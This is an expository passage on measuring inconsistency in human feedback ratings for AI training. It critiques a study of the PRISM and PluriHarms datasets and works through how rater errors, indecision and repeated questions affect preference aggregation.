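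People's stated preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes two ways to find out how someone trades off two criteria. The person either chooses between two options or adjusts one until the two seem equally good. The more prominent criterion counts for more when people choose than when they adjust. Raters may likewise reveal one utility function when they compare answers and another when they score them one at a time.

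### Inconsistent ratings of AI systems

In datasets of human feedback, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for raters whose scores differed on similar prompts. They studied PRISM, where people scored chatbots' responses, and PluriHarms, where people scored the harmfulness of prompts.

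The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They selected pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose embeddings had a cosine similarity (maximum 1) of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

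| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. A robustness check in the same article uses the same similarity threshold but has 43,933 pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent.

Neither PRISM rate is a good measure of inconsistency, because the method matches prompts, but the raters scored responses. A rater who sees a good response and a bad response to the same prompt should score them differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the larger set, the rate also stayed between 54% and 55% whether the researchers required a similarity between prompts of 0.6 or 1. If the rate measured how often people treat like cases differently, it should fall as the cases become more alike.

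The PluriHarms ratings don't have this problem, but they come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these pairs differ in meaning. In one of those four, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its students. Raters scored the second 23 points higher on average. The researchers expected it to score higher, but their overall count of inconsistencies still includes gaps of that size.

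The other three pairs provide a better test. On these, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. The largest differences were on two requests for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0. But the average scores also differed, at 80 and 65, so many raters may have thought that the wording mattered. Similarity is a reason to check a pair, but it doesn't prove that a rater should score both prompts the same. A prompt about gaining the trust of children under 12 is very similar to one about teenagers aged 14 to 16, yet the age difference may matter a great deal.

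The clearest evidence is 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. One rater scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view. The researchers based these labels on their own interpretation of the content.

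The 44 cases don't provide an error rate either, because the researchers selected cases whose scores were at least 15 points apart and don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. A rater's scores can also change without changing the ranking. For example, someone might score a greeting at 50 next to a better reply and at 100 next to a worse one.

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how widely each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random groups of that person's scores. Raters with less variation gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. But the prompts within a theme differ in severity, so someone who scores five of them at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may be distinguishing between them more carefully than someone who scores them all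 at 90.

According to the article's abstract, removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix gives lower figures for simulated panels of five. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (about 7%). The abstract's figure is close to the sum of the two. The choice of raters matters for borderline prompts, but these results don't show that the more consistent half were right.

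### When errors look like disagreement

Suppose ten raters all prefer x to y, but each marks the wrong answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mark x is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% or so of cases, the unanimity relation leaves the pair unranked even though all ten raters have the same preference. With a 5% error rate, the pair is still unranked about 40% of the time.

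The problem grows with the number of pairs. If the raters share a complete ranking of four answers and make independent errors on all six pairs, they have about a 0.2% chance of agreeing on the whole ranking.

With one answer from each rater, such errors look the same as real dissent, since ten raters from a population with 10% firm dissenters would also agree on x about 35% of the time. Repeated questions separate the two cases, as the earlier formula for persistent disagreement implies:

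| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers x, 10% errors | 18% | 18% |
| 10% firmly prefer y, no errors | 18% | 0% |
| 10% firmly prefer y, 10% errors | 30% | 18% |
| Everyone is undecided and guesses | 50% | 50% |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who guesses but not to measure a careful rater's error rate precisely. A rater who makes errors 10% of the time will contradict themselves on about 18% of repeats, but with only 20 repeats, the standard error of that rate is nearly 9 percentage points.

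Estimating the error rate takes far fewer judgments than correcting the errors. If each of the ten raters judges every pair three times and the researchers take each person's majority answer, the chance of unanimity rises from 35% to 75%. With five judgments per pair, it reaches 92%. These figures assume that errors are independent. A rater who remembers their first answer will look more reliable than they are.

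### A "cannot say" option and models of error

A "cannot say" option deals with indecision rather than slips. Suppose eight of ten raters prefer x and two can't decide. If the form forces a choice and the two guess at random, there is a 75% chance that at least one marks y and looks like a dissenter. With the option, eight raters mark x and two mark "cannot say". The unanimity relation still leaves the pair unranked, but the developers know that indecision is the reason and can decide whether it should block a verdict.

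The option also seems to make the remaining answers more coherent. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people stated when they had the other options. Including violations that involved ties raises the second figure to 3.3%. However, 94% of the people who said "don't know" at least once also reversed a clear preference elsewhere, so the option captures only part of the inconsistency. Raters paid per item might also use it to skip difficult comparisons.

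Developers can also represent these answers with a single utility function for each person. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) does this and treats "indecisive" as a third response that can have various causes. For example, someone might be undecided whenever two scores are less than one point apart. That rule predicts indecision between options of similar value, while a set of utility functions can also produce it between options that are good in very different ways. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people hesitated over gambles with very different payoffs, which fits the set better, though such gambles can still be close in overall value.

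Researchers can use statistical models to account for errors without asking raters new questions, if the data record who made each choice. Suppose ten raters each judge the same 100 pairs, and on every pair one rater disagrees with the other nine. If these contrary votes are random errors, each rater will have cast about ten of them. If one rater cast all 100, a lasting difference between that rater and the others is much more likely. A model with a separate utility function and error rate for each rater can use this pattern.

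But careless and undecided raters are hard to tell apart with these models, since both may choose almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers might exclude careless answers, but they should improve the question if raters are constructing their preferences on the spot. Most error models also assume that mistakes are equally likely in either direction. If tired raters all tend to choose the longer answer, such a model will treat that habit as a shared preference for length.

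A 90% threshold would recover the ten raters' shared preference about 74% of the time, but it would also overrule a lone rater with a real objection. Repetition takes fewer questions if only the raters who cast contrary votes are asked again, and a contrary vote counts only if the rater repeats it. With ten raters and a 10% error rate, this adds an average of one question per pair and raises the chance of unanimity to about 90%. It favors the majority, since nobody checks the votes for x. A firm dissenter with the same error rate has an 81% chance of registering the objection, down from 90%, and may also take the second question as a hint that the first answer was wrong.
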